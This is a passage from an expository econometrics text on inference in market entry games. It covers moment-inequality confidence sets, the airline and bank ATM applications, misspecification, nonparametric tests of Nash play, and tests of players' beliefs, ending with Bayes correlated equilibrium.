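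The table gives 95% confidence ranges for how much each carrier's presence changes its rivals' profits, in units set by the spread of the hidden shocks.

| Carrier present | Effect on rivals' profits |
|---|---|
| **Any carrier, if all effects are equal** | −14.2 to −10.6 |
| **American** | −10.9 to −8.8 |
| **Delta** | −10.0 to −8.6 |
| **United** | −10.1 to −4.9 |
| **Medium-sized carriers** | −11.5 to −9.4 |
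| **Southwest** | −12.9 to −11.0 |
| **Small low-cost carriers** | −19.6 to −14.6 |

Once the effects could differ, 52% of markets had equilibria with different numbers of entrants, which the earlier assumption had ruled out. The estimated effect of a route's length on profit also fell, from between 4.4 and 7.0 to between 0.1 and 1.0.

They also predicted what would happen if Congress repealed the Wright Amendment, a 1979 law that restricted flights from Dallas Love Field to airports in a few mostly nearby states. In their model, the share of the airport's 93 markets that no airline served would fall by about 64% after repeal. This prediction does not depend on equilibrium selection because, when rivals can only reduce a firm's profits, a market is empty only if no firm could make money there alone, and then no other equilibrium exists. For individual airlines, the model gives only upper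 limits. Southwest, for example, might serve as many as 47% of the newly served markets.

Ciliberto and Tamer worried that such large changes might be overestimates. As a check, they noted that after a partial repeal in 2006, Southwest began offering one-stop or connecting trips from Love Field to 43 cities beyond the restricted area. This supports the predicted direction of the changes but not their size.

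### Comparing profits with those from other actions

Pakes, Porter and colleagues (2011), in *Moment Inequalities and Their Application*, avoid computing equilibria altogether. They start from the fact that a player who maximizes expected profit must have expected the chosen action to pay at least as much as any alternative. If errors in expectations average out over many decisions, then

E[profit from the chosen action − profit from the alternative] ≥ 0.

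One application of this method covers 291 banks in ten Massachusetts markets in 2002, each of which had to decide how many cash machines to install. Let θ be the average cost of a machine. On average, the last machine each bank installed should have added at least θ to its revenue, and one more machine should have added less than θ. A model of how customers choose banks was used to estimate the revenue each bank would have had with one machine more or one fewer. The two averages imply that θ was between $24,452 and $25,283.

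The observer cannot see two kinds of factors. Some, such as surprises and errors in the revenue figures, did not influence the bank's decision, so they average zero whatever the bank chose. Others, such as an unusually cheap site, were known to the bank and affected its decision. Banks with low costs install more machines, so an average over only the banks that made a particular choice would be biased.

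Pakes and colleagues avoid most of this bias by making the same comparison for every bank. Each bank's hidden cost then enters the average once, and these costs average zero by definition. But the 5.5% of banks with no machines cannot have one fewer, and they probably face higher costs than the rest. Leaving them out makes the upper bound on θ too low. Pakes and colleagues assume that hidden costs are spread symmetrically around their average, so they can use the low-cost banks to correct for the missing high-cost ones. This raises the upper bound to roughly $26,500.

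This method does not require a particular family of distributions, an equilibrium selection rule or a description of what each bank knows about the others, but the observer must be able to calculate the profits from actions that nobody took. The method also assumes more than rationalizability, which allows every bank to be too optimistic. If all the banks overestimated the revenue from their last machine, that machine could earn less than θ on average even though each bank did its best given its beliefs.

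### From sample moments to a confidence set

Suppose an observer has data on 400 markets in the earlier two-firm entry game, with independent standard normal profits and the same competition effect δ for both firms. Both firms enter 32 of the markets, or 8%. The level-1 bounds are then

(1 − Φ(δ))² ≤ P(both enter) ≤ 0.25.

To test a value of δ, the observer subtracts the lower bound from the observed share of 8% and divides the difference by its standard error, √(0.08 × 0.92/400), or 1.36 percentage points. This division, called studentizing, puts inequalities measured with different precision on the same scale. The observer then squares each violation, counts satisfied inequalities as zero, and sums the results to get the test statistic.

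| δ | Lower bound | Observed share minus bound | In standard errors | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 14.6% | −6.6 points | −4.9 | 23.7 |
| **0.4** | 11.9% | −3.9 points | −2.9 | 8.2 |
| **0.5** | 9.5% | −1.5 points | −1.1 | 1.3 |
| **1.0** | 2.5% | +5.5 points | +4.0 | 0 |

The upper bound of 25% adds nothing to the statistic, because the observed share is 17 points below it.

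The observer then needs a critical value, the largest statistic that chance could plausibly produce if δ were the true value. To find it, the observer simulates sampling errors with the same correlations as in the data, calculates the statistic each time, and takes the 95th percentile. If only the first inequality can be close to binding, the critical value is 1.645² = 2.71. The test therefore rejects δ = 0.3 and δ = 0.4 but not δ = 0.5 or δ = 1.

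Repeating the test over a grid of values of δ gives a confidence set containing every δ of at least 0.47. *Inference for Moment Inequalities* (2020) calls this inverting the test. Without the allowance for sampling error, the observed share would put the minimum at 0.57. If the model is correct, the set contains the true δ in at least 95% of large samples.

A grid becomes impractical with many parameters, because twenty values for each of ten parameters give about ten trillion combinations. Pakes and colleagues instead estimate the highest and lowest possible values of each parameter and approximate the sampling errors around those endpoints. Ciliberto and Tamer report the smallest box that contains their confidence region, so some combinations of values inside the box may not fit the data.

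### Slack inequalities and moment selection

The simulation depends on how slack each inequality is in the population, meaning how far it is from holding with equality. The observer does not know this. The cautious approach is to assume that no inequality is slack, because chance violations are then most likely, but this makes the critical value too large when some inequalities are very slack.

In the example, both inequalities concern the same share, so a sampling error that violates one helps to satisfy the other. If both were binding, the statistic would be the square of a single standard normal variable, and the critical value would be 3.84 instead of 2.71. The upper bound, though far from the data, would then lower the start of the confidence set from 0.47 to 0.45.

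The problem gets worse as the number of inequalities grows. Suppose the observer adds nine very slack inequalities from independent data. They add nothing to the statistic, but if the simulation treats all ten inequalities as binding, the critical value rises to about 11.8. The test would then accept a δ of 0.4, whose statistic is 8.2, so adding correct but irrelevant information has made the test weaker.

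Andrews and Soares (2010), in *Inference for Parameters Defined by Moment Inequalities Using Generalized Moment Selection*, solve this by using the data to judge which inequalities matter. In one version, the simulation leaves out any inequality that is slack by more than a threshold, which grows slowly with the sample size n. A common choice is √(ln n) standard errors, or 2.4 for 400 markets. The nine irrelevant inequalities and the upper bound of 25% are all slack by more than this, so the critical value returns to 2.71 and the test again rejects 0.4. At a δ of 1, the simulation also leaves out the lower bound, but the statistic is zero, so the test still does not reject this value.

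The threshold cannot be zero. An inequality that binds exactly in the population looks slack in about half of all samples, and leaving it out would make the critical value too small. Standard large-sample approximations do not help, because they change abruptly when an inequality goes from binding to very slightly slack, while the statistic's actual distribution in a sample of a given size changes smoothly. A reliable procedure must therefore control errors uniformly, including when inequalities are almost binding. Andrews and Soares prove that their procedure does so in large samples without being needlessly conservative.

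In smaller samples, the result can depend on the threshold. *Inference for Parameters Defined by Moment Inequalities* (Andrews and Barwick, 2012) provides a way to choose the threshold from the data and a correction to the critical value. *Inference for Linear Conditional Moment Inequalities* (Andrews, Roth and Pakes) provides tests for inequalities with a particular linear structure. Andrews, Roth and Pakes recommend a hybrid of the cautious approach and a method that slack inequalities barely affect.

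### Markets with different characteristics

When markets differ in size or distance, each inequality has to hold for every kind of market, and averaging over all markets can hide a violation. If the share of markets with two entrants is 5 points below its lower bound in half the markets and 10 points above it in the other half, the share is on average 2.5 points above the bound. To detect the violation, the observer has to test the two groups separately. More generally, the observer can multiply each inequality by any nonnegative function of the market characteristics. A negative weight would reverse the inequality.

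For characteristics that vary continuously, Andrews and Shi (2013) proposed using many such functions, which can pick out broad or narrow groups of markets. The number of inequalities grows with the sample, and the confidence set shrinks to the identified set (*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, 2019). But each extra function adds computing time (*Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification*, 2024).

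Many researchers, including Ciliberto and Tamer, sort markets into a few groups. Tamer and Walker (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, warn that this can discard much of the information in the data. They instead estimate the probability of each outcome as a flexible function of the characteristics. Their Bayesian method produces many plausible versions of that function, and they compute the identified set for each.

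### Sharp inequalities from random sets

Bounding each outcome separately can also miss restrictions on combinations of outcomes, as the level-1 bounds did in the two-firm game. To catch these, economists treat the equilibria at each draw of the hidden shocks as a random set, from which an unknown selection rule picks one outcome. For any group of outcomes A, the firms must end up in A whenever every equilibrium is in A, so

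P(outcome is in A) ≥ P(every equilibrium is in A).

Galichon and Henry showed in 2011 that a parameter value belongs to the sharp identified set if these inequalities hold for every group A. For pure strategies, this is equivalent to the method of Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari, which checks every weighted sum of outcome probabilities. Ciliberto and Tamer's bounds use only groups that contain a single outcome or all outcomes but one, so their identified set is not generally sharp.

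The difficulty is the number of groups. With two firms, there are four possible outcomes and 14 groups worth checking. With six airlines, there are 64 outcomes and more than 18 quintillion groups. Many of the inequalities are redundant, but Li and Henry (2026) note in *Indirect Inference in Incomplete and Partially Identified Econometric Models* that the rest are often still too many for existing tests. Researchers then choose a manageable number of them, and it is hard to tell how much information they lose by leaving out the others.

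Li and Henry choose a summary of the data instead, such as regressions of each firm's entry on its characteristics. For each parameter value, they compute how closely the model can match that summary under the most favourable selection rule. In a simulated game with 100 potential entrants and 5,000 observations, testing one parameter value took one to three seconds on an ordinary computer. Because the method uses only the information in the summary, the resulting set of parameter values may not be sharp, but the observer can see what information was left out. Adding rivals' characteristics to the regressions made the confidence intervals for the effects of competition much shorter.

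Botosaru and colleagues keep all the information when the number of outcomes is finite. Their linear programs put an upper and a lower bound on the mismatch between the model and the data. If the upper bound is zero, the parameter value belongs to the identified set, and if the lower bound is positive, it does not. Otherwise, they add more possible values of the hidden shocks and recompute the bounds. For samples, they find critical values with a version of the bootstrap, which simulates new samples from the data.

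Li (2026), in *Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions*, applies similar ideas to predictions about policy. Li treats the prediction as another unknown parameter and finds the values that fit both the data and the model. Researchers usually estimate the parameters first and then simulate the new policy, which is difficult when there are several equilibria. The observer can also replace the assumption of normal shocks with a weaker one, for example that each firm's shock has a median of zero whatever the market's characteristics.

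### Testing the model as well as its parameters

In the worked example, values of δ above 0.47 still fit the data, so rejecting a δ of 0.3 is not evidence against level-1 rationality. The model fails only if no parameter value fits, as in the earlier audit example.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* reports that several authors propose rejecting the model when the confidence set is empty. If the model is correct, a 95% confidence set excludes the true value at most 5% of the time in large samples, so it is empty at most 5% of the time.

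Some confidence sets can never be empty. Ciliberto and Tamer compare each parameter value's violations with the smallest violations that any value achieves. The best-fitting value therefore always passes, however badly it fits, so their confidence region cannot reject the model. They left misspecification, where the model's assumptions are wrong, to later research.

A misspecified model can also make the estimates look more precise than they are. Suppose the data give a lower and an upper bound on a parameter, each with a standard error of 1, and the test rejects any value that violates either bound by more than 2.

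| Estimated lower bound | Estimated upper bound | Values that pass |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 14 | 8 to 16 |
| **12** | 12 | 10 to 14 |
| **13** | 11 | 11 to 13 |
| **15** | 9 | None |

In the third row, the bounds contradict each other, but not by enough for the test to reject the model. The range of 11 to 13 looks like a precise estimate, but it is narrow only because few values come close to satisfying both bounds. Andrews and Kwon, in *Misspecified Moment Inequality Models*, call this spurious precision.

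Something similar may have happened with the cash machines. With the basic comparisons and the correction for banks without machines, the 95% confidence interval for θ ran from $20,472 to $30,402. Pakes and colleagues then added inequalities that weighted banks by the market's population, the number of competitors and the bank's number of branches. No value of θ satisfied all of them in the sample. The best-fitting value was $20,273, well below the earlier bounds, but the confidence interval was narrower, running from $17,349 to $24,535.

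Sampling error could make the estimated lower bound exceed the upper bound even in a correct model. The lower bound is the highest of several estimates and the upper bound is the lowest of several, so the two tend to cross when there are many inequalities. But Pakes and colleagues also ran a formal specification test, and it rejected the model. The added characteristics may be related to the hidden costs, for example if banks with many branches can install machines more cheaply, so the rejection does not show that the banks failed to maximize their expected profits.

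Andrews and Kwon construct confidence sets that remain valid when no parameter value satisfies every inequality. These sets cover a pseudo-true value, a value that comes as close as possible, by some measure, to satisfying the inequalities. In the third row of the table, for example, 12 violates each bound by 1, and any other value violates one of them by more.

The pseudo-true value may depend on which inequalities the observer chooses. *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* therefore defines a pseudo-true set that stays the same whichever inequalities the observer uses to describe the model's sharp predictions. Even so, a pseudo-true value can be far from the firms' actual payoffs when its confidence set is valid.

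Andrews and Kwon also warn that specification tests often fail to detect a wrong model, so passing one is weak evidence that the model is right. They propose diagnostics that do not treat a failure to find misspecification as evidence that the model is right. Tamer and Walker instead calculate the probability, given the data, that the identified set is empty. In large samples, this probability approaches one if no parameter value is consistent with the data. No such diagnostic can detect a wrong model if some parameter values still fit, as when cautious firms produce the same entry rates as Nash play.

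## Nonparametric tests on entry decisions across many markets

When no parameter value fits an entry model, the assumed profit function may be wrong even if firms are playing a Nash equilibrium. Ciliberto and Tamer, for example, assume that a firm's profit is the sum of separate effects and a normally distributed shock. Lazzati and colleagues drop both assumptions and specify only the direction of each effect, such as that a larger market makes entry more attractive and a rival makes it less attractive.

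Firms are assumed to know each other's profits and play a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium in every market. Subject to two restrictions, profits can differ between markets in any way, firms' profits within a market can be related, and firms can select among equilibria in any way.

One restriction is single crossing, which means that a player who prefers a higher action to a lower one must still prefer it when the others' actions or the player's own covariates rise. For two competing firms, we reverse the order of the rival's actions, so a firm that would enter against a rival must also enter if the rival stays out. Single crossing restricts how players rank actions, but not the size of the payoff differences. We also assume that players are never indifferent, since indifference could justify any choice.

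The other restriction, conditional independence, requires the distribution of profit functions to be the same at every value of the covariates. Without it, any data would pass the test, because each kind of market could have its own distribution of profit functions.

### Group types and revealed monotonicity

Lazzati and colleagues give an example in which two advantages can raise firm 2's profit, while firm 1's situation never changes. Suppose the advantages are a nearby depot and a local tax break. The table shows how many of every 12 markets where firm 2 has the same advantages end in each outcome.

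| | Neither enters | Only firm 1 | Only firm 2 | Both enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No advantage** | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **Depot** | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| **Tax break** | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The observer sees each pair of firms in only one of these situations. A group type is a complete list of what a pair would do in all three. With four outcomes and three situations, there are 4³ = 64 group types, no matter how much profits vary.

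The revealed monotonicity axiom determines which group types are consistent with Nash play and single crossing. Let yᵢ be player i's action, y₋ᵢ the others' actions and xᵢ player i's covariates, and let a prime mark a second situation. For every player and every two situations,

if (y′₋ᵢ, x′ᵢ) ≥ (y₋ᵢ, xᵢ), then y′ᵢ ≥ yᵢ.

In the example, one group type has both firms entering when neither has an advantage, but both staying out when firm 2 has a tax break. Since firm 2 entered against a rival without the tax break, it should also enter with the tax break and no rival. The axiom therefore rules out this type, along with 47 others, leaving 16 of the 64.

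The axiom is necessary, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that it is also sufficient by constructing suitable profit functions for any group type that satisfies it. Even when firm 2 gains an advantage, the axiom allows a pair to switch from only firm 2 entering to only firm 1 entering, because both outcomes may be equilibria in both situations.

The data fit the model if some mixture of the permitted group types reproduces the observed shares. Here, seven types are enough.

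| Weight, out of 12 | No advantage | Depot | Tax break |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Neither | Only firm 2 | Neither |
| **2** | Neither | Neither | Only firm 2 |
| **2** | Only firm 1 | Both | Only firm 1 |
| **1** | Only firm 1 | Only firm 1 | Both |
| **1** | Only firm 1 | Only firm 1 | Only firm 1 |
| **2** | Both | Both | Both |
| **3** | Only firm 2 | Only firm 2 | Only firm 2 |

The usual additive model, in which a depot and a tax break each add their own fixed amount to firm 2's profit whatever the firm's hidden shock, cannot explain the same data. The depot raises the number of markets with two entrants from 2 to 4, and the tax break raises it only to 3, so the depot must be worth more. But the tax break reduces the number of empty markets from 3 to 1, and the depot reduces it only to 2, so the tax break must be worth more. Equilibrium selection cannot explain this conflict, because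 when both firms enter or both stay out, that outcome is the only equilibrium. The mixture of group types avoids the conflict because some firms respond only to a depot and others only to a tax break.

Even without a functional form, the restrictions limit how far each share can move, as well as the direction. Suppose firm 1 is the only entrant in 10% of markets and both firms enter in 20%. In otherwise similar markets where firm 2 has a depot, both enter in 40%. A depot for firm 2 cannot make firm 1 more willing to enter, so the extra markets with two entrants can come only from the 10% where firm 1 was alone. The share with two entrants should therefore be at most 30%, so the rise to 40% is in the right direction but too large.

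Rationalizability has no such implications here. If each firm profits from entering only when its rival stays out, all four outcomes are rationalizable in every situation, as in the entry table at the beginning. Such profits satisfy single crossing, so every group type is rationalizable and no data can reject rationalizability. A rejection is therefore evidence against pure-strategy Nash play or a maintained assumption.

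### Distance from the data to the model

In a real sample, the shares will rarely match a mixture of group types exactly, even if the model is correct. To allow for this, Lazzati and colleagues adapt a test that Kitamura and Stoye published in 2018 for consumer demand. In the earlier example, shoppers buy apples and pears at two sets of prices. If 60% buy more pears than apples when pears are expensive, and 60% of a similar population buy more apples when apples are expensive, then at least 20% of people must be of a type that would do both. No such person has consistent preferences, so the observer can reject utility maximization without seeing anyone choose twice. Lazzati and colleagues use group types in place of these consumer types.

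Each group type is a list of zeros and ones that records which outcome occurs in each situation. Let B be the matrix whose columns are the permitted group types, τ a list of weights that are not negative and add up to 1, and q the observed shares. The possible mixtures Bτ form a convex set, meaning that an average of any two of them is also in the set. With N markets, the test statistic is N times the squared distance from the data to the nearest mixture:

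J = N · min over τ of ‖q − Bτ‖².

A distance of zero means that the sample fits exactly. To judge a positive distance, the observer simulates new samples from a distribution that satisfies the model and calculates how often their distance exceeds the observed one. Simulating from the nearest mixture would be unreliable, for the same reason that almost binding moment inequalities are a problem. Kitamura and Stoye therefore require a small positive weight on the group types, which shrinks the set slightly, and simulate from the nearest point in the smaller set. The required weight approaches zero as the sample grows.

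Listing every permitted group type soon becomes impossible. Smeulders, Cherchye and De Rock (2021) solved this problem for consumers with column generation, which Lazzati and colleagues use for games. The computer starts with a few group types, such as those in which no firm ever changes its action, and finds the mixture of them closest to the data. It then searches for a permitted type that would bring the mixture closer, adds it and repeats the calculation. When no such type exists, the distance between the mixture and the data is exact, even though the computer has never listed most of the types.

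This search is manageable because the revealed monotonicity axiom can be written as a set of linear inequalities. The simulations do not need a full list of permitted types either. Kitamura and Stoye require the small positive weight on every permitted type, but Lazzati and colleagues require it only on a subset whose linear combinations generate the rest.

### Airline markets again

Lazzati and colleagues applied the test to 7,882 airline markets from the second quarter of 2010, using data that Kline and Tamer collected. As in Ciliberto and Tamer's study, a market is a trip between two airports. One player is the group of low-cost carriers, such as Southwest and JetBlue, and the other is the group of all other airlines.

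The three covariates are market size and the market presence of each of the two groups of airlines. Market size is the population at the two ends of the trip. An airline's market presence is the share of all routes from an airport that it serves, averaged over the trip's two airports. A group's presence is the highest among its members. Lazzati and colleagues first split each covariate at its median, which gives eight kinds of market and 4⁸ = 65,536 group types, of which only 482 satisfy the axiom. The p-value was 0.138, so the test did not reject the model.

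A simulation suggests that this was not simply because the test is weak. Lazzati and colleagues drew 100 samples of the same size from a distribution that narrowly fails to fit the model, and the test rejected 97. When the samples came from a distribution that fits their model but not the additive one, their test rejected 8 out of 100, while Kline and Tamer's parametric method rejected all 100. These figures do not show how often the test would detect other kinds of behaviour.

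The result changed when they divided the covariates more finely.

| Groups for each presence variable | Groups for market size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 2 | 0.138 |
| **2** | 4 | 0.412 |
| **2** | 8 | 0.020 |
| **3** | 2 | 0.000 |
| **4** | 4 | 0.000 |

With quartiles for all three covariates, there are 64 kinds of market and 4⁶⁴ group types, of which at least 2⁶⁴ (about 18 quintillion) satisfy the axiom. With column generation, the test still took about three minutes, and it rejected the model. Splitting market presence into three groups was already enough to reject it.

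Passing the test with two groups is weak support for Nash play because it depends on treating very different levels of market presence as the same. Kline and Tamer's method, which uses a more general model, gave broadly the same results, including a rejection with three groups for every covariate. Relaxing the additive form therefore does not reconcile the data with Nash play.

Lazzati and colleagues say that the precise reasons for the rejection are unclear. Firms may not play pure-strategy Nash equilibria, or single crossing may fail. Conditional independence may also fail, especially for market presence. This last failure seems plausible because market presence results from an airline's earlier entry decisions. An airline may serve many routes from an airport because its hidden costs there are low, so its profit function would differ from that of an airline with few routes. Population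 is less likely to be related to costs in this way, which would help explain why the model holds up better when only market size is divided more finely.

The two-player structure could also be at fault. It leaves out competition among low-cost carriers, the number of flights each airline offers, and the fact that the same airlines meet in many markets. An airline might stay out of a rival's market to avoid retaliation elsewhere, which could be equilibrium behavior in the larger game even if it does not look like it when each market is analyzed separately.

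### Strategic behaviour and unplayed equilibria

If the data pass, the weights on group types also give information about the firms. Many weightings may reproduce the same shares, so the observer finds the largest and smallest total weight that a chosen set of types can have.

These tests can measure how often firms respond to each other. A firm is non-strategic if its choice depends only on its own covariates. In the depot example, the observer cannot rule out that every firm is non-strategic. Firm 1 makes the same choice in all three situations in each of the seven types, and firm 2 might be responding only to its own advantages.

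Explaining the airline data requires some strategic behaviour. With two groups for each covariate, Lazzati and colleagues found that low-cost carriers could be non-strategic in at most 92.3% of markets and the other airlines in at most 79.0%. These limits allow for sampling error at the 5% level. If the model is correct, low-cost carriers therefore take their rivals into account in at least 7.7% of markets, and the other airlines in at least 21%.

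Another use is to find out how often firms could have played a different equilibrium. In a market where only the low-cost carriers enter, entry by only the other airlines may also have been an equilibrium. For each of three kinds of market, the table gives the share of markets where each of these outcomes was observed and the range for the share where it was an equilibrium, whether or not the firms played it.

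| | Low-cost only, observed | Low-cost only, an equilibrium | Others only, observed | Others only, an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small market, both have low presence** | 0.6% | 11.5% to 54.4% | 68.2% | 65.8% to 69.9% |
| **Small market, only low-cost carriers have high presence** | 25.3% | 23.4% to 64.4% | 36.7% | 38.5% to 50.3% |
| **Large market, both have high presence** | 2.1% | 10.6% to 49.7% | 50.1% | 48.4% to 52.3% |

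In the first row, the low-cost carriers are almost never the only airlines serving a market, but they could have been in at least 11.5% of markets. A policymaker who could persuade firms to play a different equilibrium could therefore raise the share of markets served only by low-cost carriers without changing anyone's profits, but could do little to raise the share served only by the other airlines.

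The upper limits use information from other kinds of market. In the second row, one group of airlines is alone in 25.3% + 36.7% = 62% of markets. Without other information, entry by only the other airlines could be an equilibrium in all of them. But some group types can be excluded, namely those in which the low-cost carriers enter alone in these markets and both groups enter when the other airlines' presence is also high. Low-cost carriers in such a pair are willing to enter against a rival, so they would never leave the market to the other airlines. Excluding these types lowers the limit from 62% to 50.3%.

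Aradillas-Lopez (2011) had earlier derived bounds on unplayed equilibria from the same basic idea, that some observed outcomes cannot coexist with another equilibrium. Aradillas-Lopez's assumptions restrict how a rival's action changes a player's payoff, while those of Lazzati and colleagues restrict how it changes the player's best response. Lazzati and colleagues also use how behaviour varies with the covariates to derive their bounds.

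### Inferring the sign of an interaction

Sometimes even the direction of the interaction is unknown. If radio stations air commercials at the same time, listeners have less reason to change stations, but they may switch to a CD instead. Stations might therefore want to either coordinate or alternate their breaks.

de Paula and Tang (2012), in *Inference of Signs of Interaction Effects in Simultaneous Games With Incomplete Information*, use multiple equilibria to infer the direction. In their model, each player has private information that is independent of the others' once the observer accounts for the observed characteristics of the market. In a single Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the players' actions must then be independent too. If actions are correlated in markets with the same characteristics, the players must be using different equilibria in different markets.

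The entry game with strong competition, for example, has one equilibrium in which firm 1 enters 97% of the time and firm 2 enters 3%, and another with these roles reversed. If each equilibrium occurs in half the markets, each firm enters 50% of the time overall. If their decisions were independent, both firms would enter 25% of the time, but both enter only 0.97 × 0.03 = 2.9% of the time. The correlation is negative because each firm enters less often in the equilibrium where its rival enters more often.

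If each firm instead benefited from the other's entry, a higher entry probability for one would raise the other's, and the correlation would be positive. De Paula and Tang prove that whenever a player's strategy differs between equilibria, the covariance between that player's action and the sum of the others' actions has the same sign as the interaction effect. This holds for any payoff functions, any continuous distribution of private information and any equilibrium selection rule that does not depend on that information.

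With three or more players, some may behave the same way in every equilibrium. In one of De Paula and Tang's examples, players 2 and 3 choose an action with probabilities of about 78% and 1% in one equilibrium and the reverse in another, while player 1 chooses it 6% of the time in both. Player 1's action is then uncorrelated with the others' actions, so the sign of their effect on player 1 remains unknown. De Paula and Tang therefore test each player separately and adjust for the number of tests.

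Researchers can also infer the sign of the interaction effect from a single equilibrium if some variable affects a rival's profit but not the firm's own. Suppose this variable leads firm 2 to enter half of all markets and stay out of the other half, which are otherwise identical. Firm 1 enters 45% of the markets where firm 2 enters and 50% of the rest, so both firms enter 22.5% of all markets. If their entry decisions were independent, both would enter 0.475 × 0.5 = 23.75%. The covariance is therefore negative, so competition must hurt firm 1.

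The test's main weakness is that hidden market characteristics can also make actions correlated. Suppose two firms have no effect on each other, but each enters 80% of markets with an attractive feature that the researcher cannot see and 40% of the rest. If half the markets have the feature, both firms enter 40% of all markets, compared with 36% under independence. A researcher using the test would wrongly infer multiple equilibria and a positive interaction.

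De Paula and Tang offer a partial solution when the observer sees the same market several times and the firms play the same equilibrium each time. The observer pairs firm 1's action in one period with firm 2's in another, which removes the effect of any correlation between their private information within a period. An unobserved feature that made the market attractive to both firms and lasted from one period to the next would still cause problems.

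De Paula and Tang's results from radio station data support Sweeting's (2009) finding that stations have stronger incentives to air commercials at the same time during rush hours and in smaller markets. They did not need his assumptions that payoffs have a particular functional form and that stations are symmetric, but they did assume equilibrium. If firms were optimistic about their rivals in some markets and pessimistic in others, their actions could be correlated even in a game with only one equilibrium.

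### Testing whether beliefs are correct

Private information also makes it possible to test whether players' beliefs are correct, which equilibrium requires and rationalizability does not. The test needs a variable that affects only one player's payoff. When that variable changes, a rival's behaviour can change only because the rival expects the player to act differently.

Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020) show in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games* that such a variable makes equilibrium beliefs testable in games played over time. Their method assumes that the observer knows the distribution of private information but not the payoffs.

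In a one-period example, suppose firm 1's private shock is standard normal and its own situation is the same in three groups of markets. Firm 2's costs differ across the groups, so it enters none of the markets in the first group, half in the second and all in the third. Firm 1 enters 50%, 42% and 16% of the markets in these groups, respectively. These rates correspond to average expected profits of 0, −0.2 and −1, in units of the shock's standard deviation.

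If firm 1's beliefs were correct, its expected profit in the second group would be −0.5, halfway between its expected profits in the other two groups, and it would enter only 31% of these markets. If its beliefs are correct in the first and third groups, it must think that firm 2 enters 20% of the markets in the second group, when firm 2 actually enters 50%. An observer who assumed correct beliefs and used only the first two groups would conclude that competition reduces profit by 0.4, when it actually reduces profit by 1.

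The test needs at least three groups, because with only two the observer could always choose a competition effect under which the beliefs would be correct. The test can show that some belief is wrong, but it can identify which one only if the observer assumes the others are correct.

The assumed distribution of firms' private information may also be wrong, in which case the test can reject equilibrium even when firms' beliefs are correct. *Nonparametric Identification of Incomplete Information Discrete Games with Non-equilibrium Behaviors* (Xie, 2022) avoids this problem by comparing situations in which a firm is equally likely to enter. If the firm's private information has the same distribution in those situations, its expected profit before the private shock must also be the same, whatever form the distribution takes.

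Suppose that close to its headquarters, firm 1 enters 60%, 50% and 40% of markets when firm 2 enters 30%, 50% and 70%. Firm 2's entry rates are evenly spaced, so if firm 1's beliefs are correct, each step reduces its expected profit by the same amount. Far from its headquarters, competition may hurt firm 1 more or less, but a fall in its entry rate from 60% to 50% and then to 40% must still correspond to two equal reductions in expected profit. If its beliefs are correct there, firm 2's matching entry rates must also be evenly spaced, such as 10%, 20% and 30%. If they are instead 10%, 15% and 30%, firm 1's beliefs cannot all be correct.

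This comparison needs a variable that changes firm 1's own profit but not the distribution of its private information, and enough variation in both firms' variables to find matching entry rates. Aguirregabiria had derived a related test that does not assume a distribution, but according to Xie, it requires data on firms' revenues as well as their choices.

Xie also shows how to estimate payoffs when beliefs are sometimes wrong. The observer assumes that beliefs are correct at a few values of the payoff variables, perhaps because the firms have often faced those conditions. Beliefs at other values are left unrestricted. In a two-player game, this is enough to determine the payoffs, the distribution of private information and each player's beliefs. The observer can also test the assumption that beliefs are correct at the chosen values.

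Xie's paper contains no application, but it lists Aguirregabiria and Magesan among several studies that have rejected equilibrium using field or laboratory data. These rejections do not rule out rationalizability. In the three-group example, firm 1 chooses sensibly given what it expects, and it may have been unable to correct its mistake about firm 2 through careful reasoning.

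## Allowing for unknown information and for learning

In the three-group example, the observer concluded that firm 1's beliefs were wrong after assuming that firm 1 knew only how often firm 2 enters each kind of market. If firm 1 could sometimes tell what firm 2 was planning in a particular market, it would behave differently even with correct beliefs. Every test of equilibrium therefore also tests an assumed information structure, meaning what each player learns before acting.

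### One game with different information

*Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information* (Magnolfi and Roncoroni, 2020) illustrates this with a two-firm entry game. Each firm's profit from entering alone is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and a rival's entry reduces it by 0.5. The table shows an equilibrium for each of three information structures.

| What the firms know | Neither enters | One enters | Both enter |
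|---|---|---|---|
| **Both know each other's profits** | 25% | 69% | 6% |
| **Only firm 1 knows its rival's profits** | 28% | 61% | 11% |
| **Each knows only its own profits** | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The first row applies when the firms do not randomize. In the last row, each firm expects a rival to enter 40% of the time, and enters when it would earn more than 0.2 without one. In some markets, two firms then enter and both lose money.

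Suppose an observer sees the shares in the last row but does not know the size of the competition effect. If firms know only their own profits, an effect of 0.5 fits exactly. If they know each other's profits, no effect fits, even with mixed strategies, because an effect of up to 1 leaves at most 31% of markets empty, and with a larger effect both firms enter in at most 6% of markets. An observer who assumed that firms know each other's profits and looked only at the 16% of markets with two entrants would not notice the poor fit and would estimate an effect of 0.2, because overstating what firms know makes competition look weaker in this game.

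*Discrete Games with Flexible Information Structures* (Grieco, 2014) relaxes the usual assumptions by letting firms know part of each other's profits. In data on grocery stores, more restrictive assumptions could give qualitatively misleading predictions. Magnolfi and Roncoroni go further and allow any information structure in which each firm knows at least its own profits.

### Bayes correlated equilibrium

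Bergemann and Morris showed in 2016 that an observer doesn't need to check every possible information structure, which would be impossible. They defined Bayes correlated equilibrium using an imaginary mediator who knows everyone's type and privately recommends an action to each player. The players know their own types and how the mediator chooses its recommendations. The outcome is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying.

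Let ε be the list of types, a the list of actions and ν(a, ε) the probability that they occur together. Adding up ν(a, ε) over all actions must give the true distribution of types. In addition, for every player i, type εᵢ, recommended action aᵢ and alternative aᵢ′,

Σ ν(a, ε) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, εᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, εᵢ)] ≥ 0.

The sum runs over the other players' actions and types, which player i cannot see. These are called obedience inequalities.

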